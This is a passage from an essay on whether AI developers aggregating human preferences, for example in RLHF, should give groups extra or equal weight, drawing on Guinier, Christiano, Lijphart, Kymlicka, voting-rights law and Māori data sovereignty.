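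If monitoring finds a gap between groups, the developer can respond with what Deere and colleagues call universal policies, such as health care for everyone, or with policies that target particular groups, such as scholarships. Universal policies often help deprived groups most. Targeted ones can work faster and more visibly, but they can provoke opposition and strengthen people's identification with the favoured group. Northern Ireland and Malaysia greatly reduced inequality between groups by combining the two, although social cohesion remained fragile in both. For an AI, a universal policy might set a minimum standard of accuracy for all users, and a targeted one might pay for more training data in a badly served language. Neither policy requires permanently changing anyone's voting weight.

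Some theorists want to give disadvantaged groups more political power. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young proposed special representation only for oppressed or disadvantaged groups, including a veto over policies that directly affect them. Her proposal would therefore not have given white South Africans a veto.

Stewart and colleagues describe a measure of political inequality called relative representation, which is a group's share of positions divided by its share of the population. If we apply it to voting weight and count each person equally, it equals 1 for every group. If each of the four South African groups had one vote instead, it would be about 2.3 for white people and a third for black people. By this measure, equal group votes would create political inequality between groups. But Stewart and colleagues add that a minority with proportional representation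 can still lack power if a majority makes the decisions.

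## Do permanent minorities need group votes for protection?

A group can lose every decision even when its members are as rich and well educated as everyone else. Suppose 100 people vote on ten questions about an AI's behaviour, and the same 60 disagree with the same 40 each time. Under majority rule, the 60 win all ten, even though every vote counts equally. The 40 are a persistent minority, a group that loses on most issues because the same majority votes against it.

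People who want to protect such a minority may have any of three remedies in mind. Proportional influence gives the 40 their way on four issues. Equal influence gives each group half the total weight, so every vote is a tie, and if the groups take turns to break the ties they win five each. A veto lets either group block any change to the existing rules. At 60 to 40, proportional and equal influence differ by only one issue, but at 99 to 1 they have almost nothing in common:

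| Rule | Issues won, 60 people and 40 | Issues won, 99 people and 1 | Weight of a minority member (majority member = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 1 in both cases |
| Proportional influence | 6 and 4 | 9.9 and 0.1 | 1 in both cases |
| Equal influence for groups | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 1.5 at 60 to 40, 99 at 99 to 1 |
| Veto for each group | Existing rules stand | Existing rules stand | Either group can block the other |

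Under equal influence, the lone dissenter has as much power as the other 99 people together, so the average person wins only 5 of 10 issues, compared with 9.9 under majority rule. Proportional influence barely lowers the average, to 9.8, but the dissenter wins only one issue in a hundred. When the group splits 60 to 40, the average is 6 under majority rule, 5.2 under proportional influence and 5 under equal influence.

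A veto protects the status quo. If the existing rules suit the minority, it can keep all ten. If they suit the majority, the veto is useless to the minority because the majority can block every change the minority wants.

Part of the problem is that ballots don't record how much each issue matters to a voter. Suppose four of the ten issues matter three times as much to each of the 40 as to each of the 60. Averaging everyone's utility, with each person counted equally, gives the minority those four issues, because 40 × 3 is more than 60 × 1. But when everyone has the same amount at stake, averaging produces the same ten defeats as ballots do. To avoid that, a designer who counts persons equally has to look at the results over the whole series. For example, multiplying the number of issues that each person wins favours a split of 6 to 4 without naming any groups.

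### The complaint of people who always lose

Majority rule seems fair partly because majorities change. In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, the legal scholar Lani Guinier describes a golden rule by which today's majority treats the minority well because some of its own members may defect and leave it outnumbered tomorrow. A permanent majority lacks this incentive. Losers in one district may also hope that like-minded voters will win in another, but this can't happen if the same majority dominates every district.

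In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), Lani Guinier proposed that majorities and minorities take turns. Richard Briffault explains in *Lani Guinier and the Dilemmas of American Democracy* that the majority would still win most of the time, but the minority could count on some victories in the ordinary business of government, beyond the basic rights that constitutions already protect. In 1993, Bill Clinton nominated Guinier to run the Justice Department's civil rights division, then withdrew the nomination and called her ideas anti-democratic.

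Lani Guinier's main proposal for elections, cumulative voting, gives everyone the same number of votes. As she argues in *Tests of Political Fairness*, each voter should get as many votes as there are seats and be free to give several to one candidate. With five council seats, 100 voters have 500 votes. A united minority of 40 can put 100 votes on each of two candidates. To win four seats, the other 60 would have to spread their 300 votes over four candidates, an average of 75 each, so the minority is sure of two seats. *The Millian Thoughts of Lani Guinier* points out that she did not attack one person, one vote, and that her reforms protect people with minority viewpoints whatever their race.

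But two councillors out of five can still lose every vote by 3 to 2. Pamela Karlan (1995), in *Democracy and Dis-Appointment*, reports Guinier's warning that electing Black representatives may simply move racial polarisation from the polls into the legislature. Guinier was therefore willing to change legislatures' voting rules too, though only "under some unusual circumstances" (quoted in The New Republic's *The Tyranny of the Majority*). Briffault finds this proposal unconvincing. He doubts that it is as purely procedural as Guinier claimed and expects it to bring a lot of outside interference in how legislatures work. For instance, someone would have to judge what counts as a victory, since a majority could concede four trivial issues out of ten and keep the six that matter.

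Christiano bases his case for equal votes on treating people publicly as equals, but he thinks a persistent minority is not treated this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, he argues that people have an interest in correcting for other people's biases and in living in a world that makes sense to them. A group that never gets its way can do neither, even if the majority sincerely tries to treat it well, because the two groups disagree about what good treatment is. Indigenous peoples in some developed countries are the usual example. Christiano concludes that the majority's decisions lose some of their authority, at least over the minority.

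In *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, the philosopher C. L. Ten (2011) describes the remedy that Christiano adds, a minimum outcome standard. Under this standard, a group suffers injustice if its interests are satisfied below some threshold. A dictator could meet the standard, so Christiano wants it to supplement democratic procedures rather than replace them. A majority could also meet it without giving the group's members extra votes.

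Ten is skeptical that persistent minorities are special. Migrants, or criminals whom a vengeful public punishes too harshly, can suffer worse injustices without belonging to a group that loses on everything. And a persistent minority may exist only because interests happen to cluster, while its members have the same procedures and rights as everyone else. Arash Abizadeh would reject that last point. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, he argues that majority rule conflicts with political equality and that its defenders overlook the power people get from numbers. In the example, each of the 60 can rely on 59 allies and each of the 40 on only 39, so they have very unequal chances of getting what they want even though their votes are equal.

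Abizadeh is right that having an equal vote is not the same as having equal power, but Ten's examples of migrants and prisoners still count against protecting only groups that lose repeatedly. A minimum protection for anyone whose interests fare badly enough would cover them as well as the persistent minority.

### Lijphart's mutual vetoes

The political scientist Arend Lijphart wanted stronger guarantees. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he described how countries such as the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria had stayed democratic despite deep divisions. He called their system consociational democracy and identified four features. Leaders of all the main groups govern together in a grand coalition. Each group can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests. Parliamentary seats, government jobs and public money go to groups in proportion to their size. Each group runs its own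 affairs, such as schools, as far as possible.

The system therefore combines proportional shares, which depend on the number of people in each group, with a veto that gives every group the same blocking power. Lijphart thought the veto necessary because the majority can still outvote a minority within a grand coalition.

He saw the danger that a minority could use its veto to tyrannise everyone else, but thought it less serious than it looks. Every group has a veto, so one that overuses its own invites retaliation. Having a veto also makes a group feel secure, so it has less need to use it. And leaders can see that constant blocking would paralyse the government and hurt their own followers too.

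Brian Barry, a political philosopher, challenged Lijphart's evidence in 1975. Switzerland was one of the main examples, but Swiss voters settle many important questions by referendum, where a majority can simply win. Barry also doubted that lessons from religious and class divisions apply to ethnic ones. Churches and trade unions have leaders who can make a bargain and persuade their members to keep it, whereas members of ethnic groups can recognise one another and fight without such organisation. Ethnic conflicts are also often about whether the country should exist, which is harder to compromise on than how to run it.

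Donald Horowitz, in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), focused on the leaders' incentives. A leader who compromises can lose voters to rivals in the same group who call the compromise a betrayal. Horowitz preferred to make politicians depend on votes from outside their own group. Under Nigeria's rules for the 1979 presidential election, for example, a candidate had to win the most votes overall and at least a quarter of the vote in two thirds of the states. Horowitz also asked why a majority that can win alone would agree to give a minority a veto.

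In replies over several decades, Lijphart argued that leaders don't need to be unusually generous to share power, because they can see that the alternative may be civil war. He thought the realistic choice in deeply divided countries is often between power-sharing and no democracy. He disagreed with Horowitz, doubting that minorities would accept moderate politicians from the majority in place of their own representatives, and he pointed out that few countries had tried Horowitz's approach. In his later work, he put most weight on sharing executive power and on group autonomy, and treated the veto as secondary.

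That last change weakens the link between Lijphart's theory and group votes. Autonomy lets groups decide separately, so they don't need to agree on how much each group's vote should count.

### What vetoes have done in practice

Cyprus is the clearest case of group vetoes failing. Its 1960 constitution required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot members of parliament for any tax law. Turkish Cypriots were about 18 percent of the population and held 15 of the 50 seats, so eight members could block taxes. They did so in 1961, during disputes over municipalities and public jobs, which caused deadlock. In November 1963 President Makarios, a Greek Cypriot, proposed abolishing several of the vetoes. His proposal helped set off fighting the next month, and the shared government collapsed.

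In Belgium, three quarters of the members of a language group in parliament can suspend a bill they think would seriously harm relations between the communities. Language groups used this power only twice in its first forty years, which fits Lijphart's prediction. But Belgium took 541 days to form a government after the 2010 election, so the parties could deadlock without using the veto.

Northern Ireland's record is mixed. Under the rules that followed the 1998 peace agreement, any 30 of the Assembly's 108 members could demand, on almost any subject, that a measure win support from both unionists and nationalists. Members did so more than 100 times between 2011 and 2016. In 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 51 for same-sex marriage, but unionists used the rule to block it. The rule, meant to protect two communities, thus stopped a measure that would have helped another minority, which had no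 veto. Either community's largest party can also bring down the executive by leaving it, and Northern Ireland had no functioning government from 2017 to 2020 and from 2022 to 2024 as a result. Still, large-scale violence has not returned, though nobody can say how much the vetoes contributed to that.

Comparisons across many countries favour limits on what governments may do. *Safeguarding Democracy* (Benjamin Graham, Michael Miller and Kaare Strøm, 2017) examines democracies from 1975 to 2015. It finds that arrangements that bring groups into government, including vetoes and reserved seats, helped democracies survive only after civil conflicts, while constraints such as independent courts helped more generally. The study combines vetoes with other arrangements, so it doesn't isolate their effect. *When Should the Majority Rule?* takes the compatible view that protections for powerful minorities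 may have eased some countries' transition to democracy, but that the healthiest democracies today have only a small, robust set of limits on majorities.

### Equal votes can still leave a group without influence

American law has a way to protect groups without giving anyone's ballot extra weight, but it has recently retreated from it. In her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan illustrates the problem by imagining a state with a long history of racial discrimination. One of its six districts is a circular county where 90 percent of people are Black, and the five districts around it are 90 percent white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats, and white residents for Republicans. The legislature then cuts the circle into six slices and puts one in each of six new districts.

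If the slices are equal, each new district is about 23 percent Black. The districts can all have the same population, and everyone still has one vote, but Black voters have gone from choosing one representative in six to choosing none. Lawyers call this kind of harm vote dilution. Splitting a group across districts, as here, is "cracking". "Packing" crowds a group into one district when it could have been a majority in two.

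Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 is the main federal law against dilution. In 1980 the Court interpreted it to require proof of discriminatory purpose. Private plaintiffs filed 10 dilution suits the following year, down from 60 the year before. Congress responded in 1982 by amending the Act to prohibit practices that *result* in members of a racial group having less opportunity than others to elect representatives of their choice. The amendment also states that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its population.

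The Court set out how to apply this in *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), a case that Guinier herself litigated. Under the Gingles test, plaintiffs had to show that:

- the minority is large and geographically compact enough to be a majority in a reasonably drawn district;
- its members vote cohesively;
- the white majority votes as a bloc that usually defeats the minority's preferred candidates.

A court then looked at the "totality of circumstances", including the state's history of discrimination, to decide whether the political process was equally open. The usual remedy was to draw a district in which the minority formed a majority. Guinier came to doubt this remedy because it separates Black and white voters instead of encouraging coalitions, but the remedy did not change the weight of anyone's ballot.

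*Callais* began with Louisiana's 2022 congressional map. About a third of the state's people are Black, and they were a majority in one of its six districts. A federal judge found that the map probably violated Section 2, so the legislature drew a second majority-Black district, which stretched some 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. Other voters sued, arguing that the state had sorted people by race. On 29 April 2026 the Court agreed with them, 6 to 3.

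Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion starts from the words "less opportunity than other members of the electorate". A Republican in a mostly Democratic district has little chance of electing a Republican, and Alito sees nothing unlawful in that. He reasons that any voter can expect whatever opportunity results when the state applies its permissible criteria for drawing districts, and that minority voters are entitled to no more than this. The criteria can include protecting incumbents and helping one party, since the Court held in 2019 that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering.

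Alito also argues that the Fifteenth Amendment prohibits only intentional racial discrimination in voting, and that Congress may enforce that prohibition but not change it. He concludes that Section 2 can impose liability only when the evidence supports a strong inference that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. He also thinks conditions have changed since 1986. Black turnout now resembles that of other voters, race often correlates with party, and computers can generate so many maps that a plaintiff with a good case should be able to find a suitable one.

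The Court kept the Gingles test in name but changed each part of it. Plaintiffs must now draw their example maps without using race, and those maps must meet all of the state's legitimate goals, including its partisan ones, as well as the state's own map does. Plaintiffs must also control for party when they present evidence of bloc voting. In the final step, courts must focus on present-day intentional discrimination and give much less weight to history and its lingering effects.

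Kagan argues that this restores the purpose test that Congress rejected in 1982. Alito denies that plaintiffs need to prove intent, but she expects lower courts to read his requirements that way. In her example, the legislature could say that it split the circle to help Republicans. Because Black voters there are mostly Democrats, plaintiffs could hardly separate race from party, and the polarised voting that makes the minority lose would also defeat its claim. She also disputes that the old test needed updating, since it already stopped applying wherever segregation or racial bloc voting had declined. In Louisiana, the trial court found that as few as 12 percent of white voters supported Black voters' preferred candidates in statewide contests.

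The two justices use different baselines. Alito compares Black voters with any other voters who are outnumbered, and Kagan compares them with their white neighbours, who can elect the people they prefer. Kagan's question about results is more useful for the problem of persistent minorities. In Christiano's pure case, the majority acts in good faith, so a search for bad motives would never find the problem.

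### One model and many users

A single model can turn a modest majority into a near-total one, even though training it involves no electoral districts. In the idealised account of RLHF, $\beta$ multiplies the scores, so a larger $\beta$ pushes the model more strongly towards high-scoring responses. If two responses start out equally likely and annotators split 60 to 40 between them, $\beta = 10$ turns odds of 3 to 2 into about 58 to 1 (1.5 to the tenth power). The model then gives the majority's answer about 98 percent of the time. Over a million conversations, the minority's answer appears about 17,000 times instead of 400,000.

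This repetition makes a loss more serious, because a daily user meets it every day. It doesn't by itself create a persistent minority, since the same people might be in the majority on the next question. But two features of training make repeated losses more likely. The reward model generalises, so a pattern learned from disputes about religion can affect answers about family life, which nobody voted on. And Guinier's golden rule assumes that losers can form a new coalition and win the next round, but people who took part in a single consultation can't do that unless the company holds another. Both strengthen the case for checking who loses and acting on the result.

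A developer could adapt the old Gingles test to check whether a group is a permanent minority, by measuring whether its members tend to agree with one another, whether most other people take the opposite side, and how often the group's preferred answer loses across many topics. The group need not be racial. Frequent losses would show where equal weights leave people with little influence, but they would not prove that anyone had acted unfairly.

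An AI can also treat users differently, being blunt with one and gentle with the next. Laws often can't do this, since a country can't have one speed limit for cautious people and another for everyone else on the same road. Suppose seven of the ten disputed issues concern only the person using the AI, such as its tone or whether it suggests recipes with pork. If everyone makes their own choice on those seven and the 60 win the other three, the majority gets its way on ten issues and the minority on seven. The average person then gets their way on 8.8 issues, more than under any of the earlier rules, and no one's vote has gained weight. Laws can make some room for differences too, through religious exemptions, and Lijphart's group autonomy works in much the same way. But letting users choose for themselves removes most of the need for group votes on personal matters.

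Personal settings protect minorities only in part. Many users never state a preference, so they get the default, which the majority will probably have chosen. More importantly, a minority also has a stake in what the AI tells other people. Members of a small religion can set their own chatbot to respect their beliefs, but that doesn't change how the AI describes them to their neighbours, or whether it will help someone write abuse about them. Decisions on these questions affect everyone, as laws do, so the argument from persistent minorities still applies.

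A veto is a poor remedy even there, because it needs an acceptable status quo and an AI has to respond somehow. If the AI refuses to discuss a religion, the religion's members may dislike that as much as a hostile description. When an opinion group kept a statement out of the constitution in Anthropic's public exercise, the model fell back on the rest of its training rather than becoming neutral on the subject.

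Proportional influence makes more sense when the minority is large, because a group with 40 percent of users can reasonably expect to decide some of the shared questions. A group with 1 percent would decide almost none, while equal influence would let it decide half of them for everyone. Something like Christiano's minimum standard would serve a very small group better, such as requiring the AI to describe the group's beliefs accurately and refuse to help people harass its members. The developer would still have to decide where to set that minimum and ask the group's members whether the AI meets it.

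## Does group membership create interests that counting persons misses?

When a group is poor or repeatedly defeated, its members are the ones affected, so a designer who counts persons can find these problems by checking how those members fare. But some defenders of group votes argue that belonging to a group gives people interests that a count of individuals leaves out. They may mean that members' well-being depends on how their group fares, that some goods exist only when people share them, or that a group has interests of its own. These claims have different consequences for how to count.

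### Well-being that depends on the group

Economists usually assume that a person's utility depends on what that person does and what other people do. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, added identity, meaning a person's sense of self. They write person $j$'s utility as

$$U_j = U_j(a_j,\, a_{-j},\, I_j), \qquad I_j = I_j(a_j,\, a_{-j};\, c_j,\, \epsilon_j,\, P)$$

Here $a_j$ stands for the person's own actions, $a_{-j}$ for everyone else's, and $I_j$ for identity. Identity depends on the social categories $c_j$ that the person assigns to themselves and others, and on how closely their own characteristics $\epsilon_j$ match the ideal for their category. It also depends on $P$, the prescriptions for how people in each category should look and behave, and on each category's social status. If a popular chatbot belittles a religion and the religion's status falls, its followers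 can lose utility even if they never use the chatbot.

A designer might not want to respect all identity utility. In a telephone survey, Akerlof and Kranton described a female carpenter whose male coworker baited and teased her, and 84 percent of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that he did this because he felt less masculine. In the model he loses utility, but few people would want an AI to steer women away from carpentry to spare him. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, would have excluded antisocial preferences such as envy and malice. Anyone who counts identity utility also has to decide what to exclude, whether they count persons or groups.

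In *Behind the Mule* (1994), the political scientist Michael Dawson sought to explain why Black Americans remained politically united as their incomes grew further apart. He argued that race had affected their lives so much that they could reasonably use what was good for Black people as a guide to what was good for themselves. He called this perceived connection between personal and group interests "linked fate". *Americans' Belief in Linked Fate* (Gay, Hochschild and White, 2016) reviews seven surveys from 1984 to 2008 in which between 60 and 83 percent of Black respondents perceived linked fate to some degree.

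The belief varies a lot within the group. Pew Research Center's *Race Is Central to Identity for Black Americans* (2022) reports that 52 percent of Black adults thought that everything or most things that happen to Black people in the United States affect their own lives. The figure was 62 percent among those who considered being Black very or extremely important to their identity, and 21 percent among those who considered it less important.

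Members of advantaged groups also report linked fate. In a 2012 national election survey, 65 percent of Black, 62 percent of white and 52 percent of Latino respondents expressed it about their own group. Gay and colleagues' survey found that people felt as strong a link to others of their class as to others of their race or ethnicity, and that this feeling was rarely associated with particular political views. Verasight's *Most Americans don't tie their own fate to others of their race* (2026) found linked fate among 43 percent of 491 adults of all races. A developer therefore can't use answers to this question to tell which groups deserve extra weight. If Dawson is right, many people also already consider their group when they vote, so their ballots partly reflect its interests.

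### Counting the same interest twice

If people's utilities include concern for their group, adding up those utilities counts that concern. Suppose a developer can either improve its AI in a language that 100 people speak or add a feature that 900 other people want. Each of the 100 speakers would gain 1 unit of utility from using the AI in their language and another 4 from seeing the language prosper. Each of the other 900 would gain 0.6 units from the feature.

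| What the developer counts | Total for the language | Total for the feature | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits from personal use only | 100 | 540 | Feature |
| Each person's full utility | 500 | 540 | Feature |
| Full utilities plus a separate "group interest" of 400 | 900 | 540 | Language |
| Full utilities, with equal group votes (weight of one of the 900 = 1) | 4,500 | 540 | Language |

The "group interest" of 400 counts the speakers' 100 × 4 a second time, since their full utilities already included it. Equal group votes give each speaker nine times as much weight as anyone else because the other group is nine times as large. Both methods reverse the result without counting any benefit that the full utilities had missed.

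Data that leave out the speakers' concern for their language can also lead to the wrong decision. If seeing the language prosper were worth 5 units to each speaker instead of 4, full utilities would favour it by 600 to 540, but data on personal use alone would still favour the feature. So the case for giving the group extra weight is stronger when the data miss something that matters to its members.

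Equal group votes would correct this only by luck, however, because the correction would depend on the sizes of the groups, which don't indicate how much the data left out. In the original example, each speaker's full stake is five times the benefit from personal use, so the right correction is to multiply by 5. Equal group votes multiply by 9, or by 2 if the other group had only 200 members.

### Goods that people can only share

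It is hard to value a language by asking people about their personal use of it, because nobody can have a conversation alone. Peter Jones's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Group Rights* describes Denise Réaume's account of such "participatory" goods. Clean air is available to everyone, but each person breathes it separately and would benefit from it even if nobody else did. Friendship, team games and a common language benefit one person only if others enjoy them too.

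The philosopher Charles Taylor concludes that some goods are irreducibly social. His main example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), is French in Quebec. Quebec's language laws serve people who currently want to speak French, and they also try to ensure that future generations will think of themselves as French speakers.

Counting persons can include the wishes of today's French speakers and the well-being of people not yet born. It conflicts with Taylor's view only if future Quebecers would be just as happy growing up in English. In that case, the disappearance of French would not reduce their well-being, but someone who values the language for its own sake could still think that something valuable had been lost. A designer who agreed would have to give up normative individualism, the view that only individuals ultimately matter.

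Will Kymlicka, a leading theorist of multiculturalism, defends minority cultures by appealing to the interests of their individual members. He thinks that a culture gives individuals meaningful options to choose from, and that their self-respect depends partly on how others regard it. The majority can outbid or outvote a minority on decisions that affect whether the minority's culture survives. Because people don't choose the culture they are born into, he considers this an unfair disadvantage that the majority should help to correct.

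He proposes different remedies for different groups. Indigenous peoples and other national minorities should govern themselves, while immigrants should get help, such as exemptions from certain laws, to integrate without giving up their traditions. He also allows special seats in legislatures as a temporary remedy for systematic disadvantage. He doesn't propose a permanent equal vote for every group.

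According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, people can have a collective right to a public good if they have an interest in it as members of a group. Their combined interests must be strong enough to impose a duty on others, when no single member's interest would be. Jones gives the example of a city with dangerous traffic, where the combined interest of all pedestrians in safety might oblige the city to build a network of walkways, even though one pedestrian's interest can't.

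On Raz's account, a group's size affects both whether it has a right and how much weight that right has. Other things being equal, a million speakers have a stronger claim to public services in their language than a thousand do. Réaume and others dislike making rights depend on adding up interests, but Jones points out that numbers are hard to ignore when several language groups want a service that costs money. Raz's theory supports taking shared goods seriously while counting people, and it conflicts with giving every group the same weight regardless of size.

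### Does anyone need a culture of their own?

Jeremy Waldron doubts that people need a particular culture. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, he warns against assuming that communities are ready-made and separate. Americans have drawn on the Bible, Roman mythology and the Grimms' fairy tales, which don't all come from one culture. Waldron thinks people need cultural materials from somewhere. He also thinks that protecting a culture tends to favour one supposedly pure version of it and make the culture less able to adapt.

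Kymlicka agrees that cultures borrow from one another. But he replies that borrowed stories and ideas become meaningful once they are part of a shared social life, which requires a shared language. He wants to let members continue their practices for as long as they wish, while leaving them free to change those practices.

The training data of a large language model resemble Waldron's picture, since they mix material from all over the world. But the AI has to answer in some language, and English speakers get good answers in theirs without asking for special treatment. Kymlicka's reply is therefore more convincing for languages than for customs, where protecting a culture could mean having the AI repeat one official description of it.

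In *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, Kukathas (1997) objects that politics helps create the groups whose interests Kymlicka wants to protect. Kymlicka gives national minorities stronger rights than immigrants because they typically have a "societal culture", with its own institutions and shared language. But Chinese Malaysians, whom he would class as an immigrant group, have their own schools, newspapers and broadcasters. The Ngarrindjeri of South Australia, a national minority, have no such institutions, and those who want to live by their traditions have to learn those traditions first. Kukathas adds that group rights encourage people to present themselves as whatever kind of group qualifies, and tie members' interests to the views of the group's elites. He would rather the state left groups alone and protected each individual's freedom to join or leave them.

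Kymlicka thinks this kind of neglect is impossible, because even a government without an official religion must choose a language for its schools. To limit the power of elites, he supports protecting a minority from outsiders' decisions but opposes restricting members' freedom to question their own traditions. Kukathas doubts that the second principle achieves much, because Kymlicka is reluctant to let outsiders enforce it.

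An AI company can't be neutral about language either, because its choices of training data and tests determine which languages its AI speaks well. Kukathas's worry about incentives applies most strongly to a list of groups with guaranteed votes, because leaders would gain power by getting their groups listed. Paying for better data in a neglected language gives leaders less of this incentive, and it can benefit anyone who speaks or learns the language.

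### What comparisons of answers leave out

The preference data used in RLHF usually come from people choosing between two answers, and these choices can fail to reveal an interest that those people share. Suppose a language has 100 speakers who also know English, and an AI gives slightly better answers in English. A speaker who chooses English gains 1 unit, but the choice weakens the language a little, so all 100 speakers lose 0.02. Each speaker prefers English, because their own choice gains them 1 and loses them only 0.02. But if all 100 choose it, each gains 1 and loses 100 × 0.02 = 2, a net loss of 1.

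All 100 speakers would choose English in the comparisons. Giving their group more weight would make the result worse by amplifying choices that don't reflect what they want for their language. To learn what they want, the developer would have to ask a different question, such as whether the AI should use the language by default with people who speak it.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI*, point out that pairwise comparisons omit more than the strength of a preference. They don't record why someone preferred an answer, separate what people want for themselves from what they think would be good for the public, or let people raise a concern that neither answer touches on. For example, a follower of a small religion might be shown two answers about her religion's wedding customs and choose the clearer one, even though its mocking tone would worry her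 if millions of people read it, and the data would record only her choice.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 written responses from the PRISM survey, in which participants described in two to five sentences how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, while others wanted the AI to state unpopular views. Many attached conditions, such as that the AI should never sound human unless the user asks it to. In a sample of 50 PRISM conversations, they also found two cases in which a user had picked the answer with the most factual mistakes. People's choices between answers can therefore fail to reflect even the value they request most often.

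The study gives no direct evidence that people want an AI to protect their group's standing or language. No participant asked for a sense of belonging, one of the values the researchers looked for. But the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote whatever came to mind about an AI's personality, and people worried about a disappearing language might well say more if asked.

### Interests that people have not yet formed

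Asking better questions doesn't help if people haven't had a chance to work out what they want. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge uses the term "uncrystallized" for interests that people haven't yet worked out. Mansbridge (1999) argues in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that disadvantaged groups with uncrystallized interests benefit from representatives who are members themselves, because those representatives can use their own experience to respond when a new issue comes up.

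One of her examples is Carol Moseley Braun, who in 1993 was the only Black member of the US Senate. The Senate was considering whether to renew a patent on the insignia of the United Daughters of the Confederacy, which included the Confederate flag. Few voters could have had an opinion on this in advance. The Senate at first supported renewal, but after Moseley Braun spoke against it, enough senators changed their minds to defeat it. She had only one of the hundred votes, and giving her more would have done less than her speech did.

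Mansbridge's argument is therefore mainly about deliberation, where a few members may be enough to contribute a group's knowledge. When a legislature votes to settle conflicts of interest, she thinks groups should have power in proportion to their numbers. She also recognises that choosing representatives by group has drawbacks, which she considers most worth accepting where members distrust outsiders, where their interests are uncrystallized, or where a history of subordination has led people to doubt that members can govern. In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, she repeats that the need for group representation varies with the context.

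People probably haven't yet worked out many of their interests in AI. Few have considered, for example, what might happen to their community if its children learned its history from chatbots. A developer could pay members of a small community to use a model for several weeks, discuss what they notice and propose changes before anyone votes. This would give the community a larger part in finding problems, while each member's vote would still count the same as anyone else's.

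### Groups with interests of their own

All of these interests belong to individuals, even when people can only satisfy them together. Jones calls a group right "collective" if the members hold it jointly and "corporate" if the group holds it as a single entity. A football club's interest in winning, for example, comes before its members' interests as members. Dropping a player in poor form may serve the club, and so serve him as a member, even though he would personally rather play.

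In *Group rights and shared interests*, Adina Preda argues that the collective view is unstable. She thinks a right that rests on interests can belong to a group only if, as the corporate view holds, the group has an interest that doesn't reduce to its members' interests. If she is right, an apparent collective right is either a set of individual rights or a corporate right.

Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best-known defence of groups as agents. A group is an agent if it can form beliefs and goals, act on them and keep them reasonably consistent. They show that a group's judgments can differ from those of most of its members. For example, a three-person council might have a rule to release some recordings if, and only if, doing so is both safe and useful. Ana thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but useless, and Cara thinks it is useful but unsafe. The council finds by two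 votes to one that release is safe, and by the same margin that it is useful. If it sticks to its findings, it must release the recordings, although two of its three members would refuse.

Asking individuals what they prefer may not reveal a group's decision, but that doesn't show that the group's well-being matters in addition to theirs. List and Pettit hold that something is good only if it is good for individual people or other sentient beings, so they would give group agents fewer rights than people have, and only rights that benefit individuals.

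Their criteria also pick out different groups from the ones supporters of group votes usually have in mind. Companies, churches and states can make decisions as groups, but an ethnic group or all the speakers of a language usually can't, because they have no shared procedure for doing so. If agency entitled a group to a vote over an AI's values, OpenAI would have a stronger claim than the world's Bengali speakers.

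Miodrag Jovanović avoids this result by arguing that national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups can have value that doesn't depend on their contribution to anyone's well-being. Even then, giving these groups equal votes would require a further argument that they are all equally valuable. It is widely accepted that persons have equal value, but applying the same premise to groups would give a religion a second vote whenever it split in two.

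### Authority over Māori data

Indigenous peoples who make claims about AI often want control over particular matters instead of a larger share of a general vote. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The principles respond to an earlier movement to make scientific data easy to find and reuse, which paid little attention to who would benefit. They also build on the 2007 United Nations declaration on Indigenous peoples' rights, which includes a right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge.

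Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, applies similar ideas to AI. In 2018 it ran a competition in which people recorded themselves reading Māori sentences, and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It refused to give the recordings to outside technology companies and used them to build its own speech recognition tools. Under its licence, Te Hiku is the guardian of the data rather than the owner, and others may use the data only in ways that benefit Māori.

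A vote would not give Māori this control, however the votes were weighted. Nearly 900,000 people identified as Māori in New Zealand's 2023 census, about 0.01 percent of the world's population. If each of the world's 6,500 or so languages had one vote, Māori would have about 0.015 percent of the votes. Either way, people with no connection to Māori recordings would have almost all the power over them.

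Authority determines who decides a matter, whereas a vote gives someone a share in a joint decision. Te Hiku's claim covers certain recordings and what people build from them, so it doesn't give Māori extra influence over how an AI answers tax questions in Brazil. Unlike a veto over a company's whole set of rules, it leaves other people free to train models on other data. It is also compatible with counting persons equally, both in the general aggregate and when Māori make decisions among themselves.

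The claim also has a historical basis that many other groups' claims lack. The Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi, signed in 1840, promised chiefs continued authority over their treasures, and in 1986 a tribunal found that the language was one of them. Someone who accepts only the collective view of group rights can still support the claim, since the people who speak and inherit the language have a joint interest in its future. But these people need an organisation to exercise the right for them, and some Māori might prefer to share their recordings with a large company in return for better tools.

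Authority is also worth little if nobody enforces it. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. The audio included Māori speech, and Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission. Even if Māori had full control of the recordings, a developer would still have to aggregate everyone's preferences about what an AI should tell the rest of the world about Māori history or beliefs.

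## What happens to people who belong to several groups at once?

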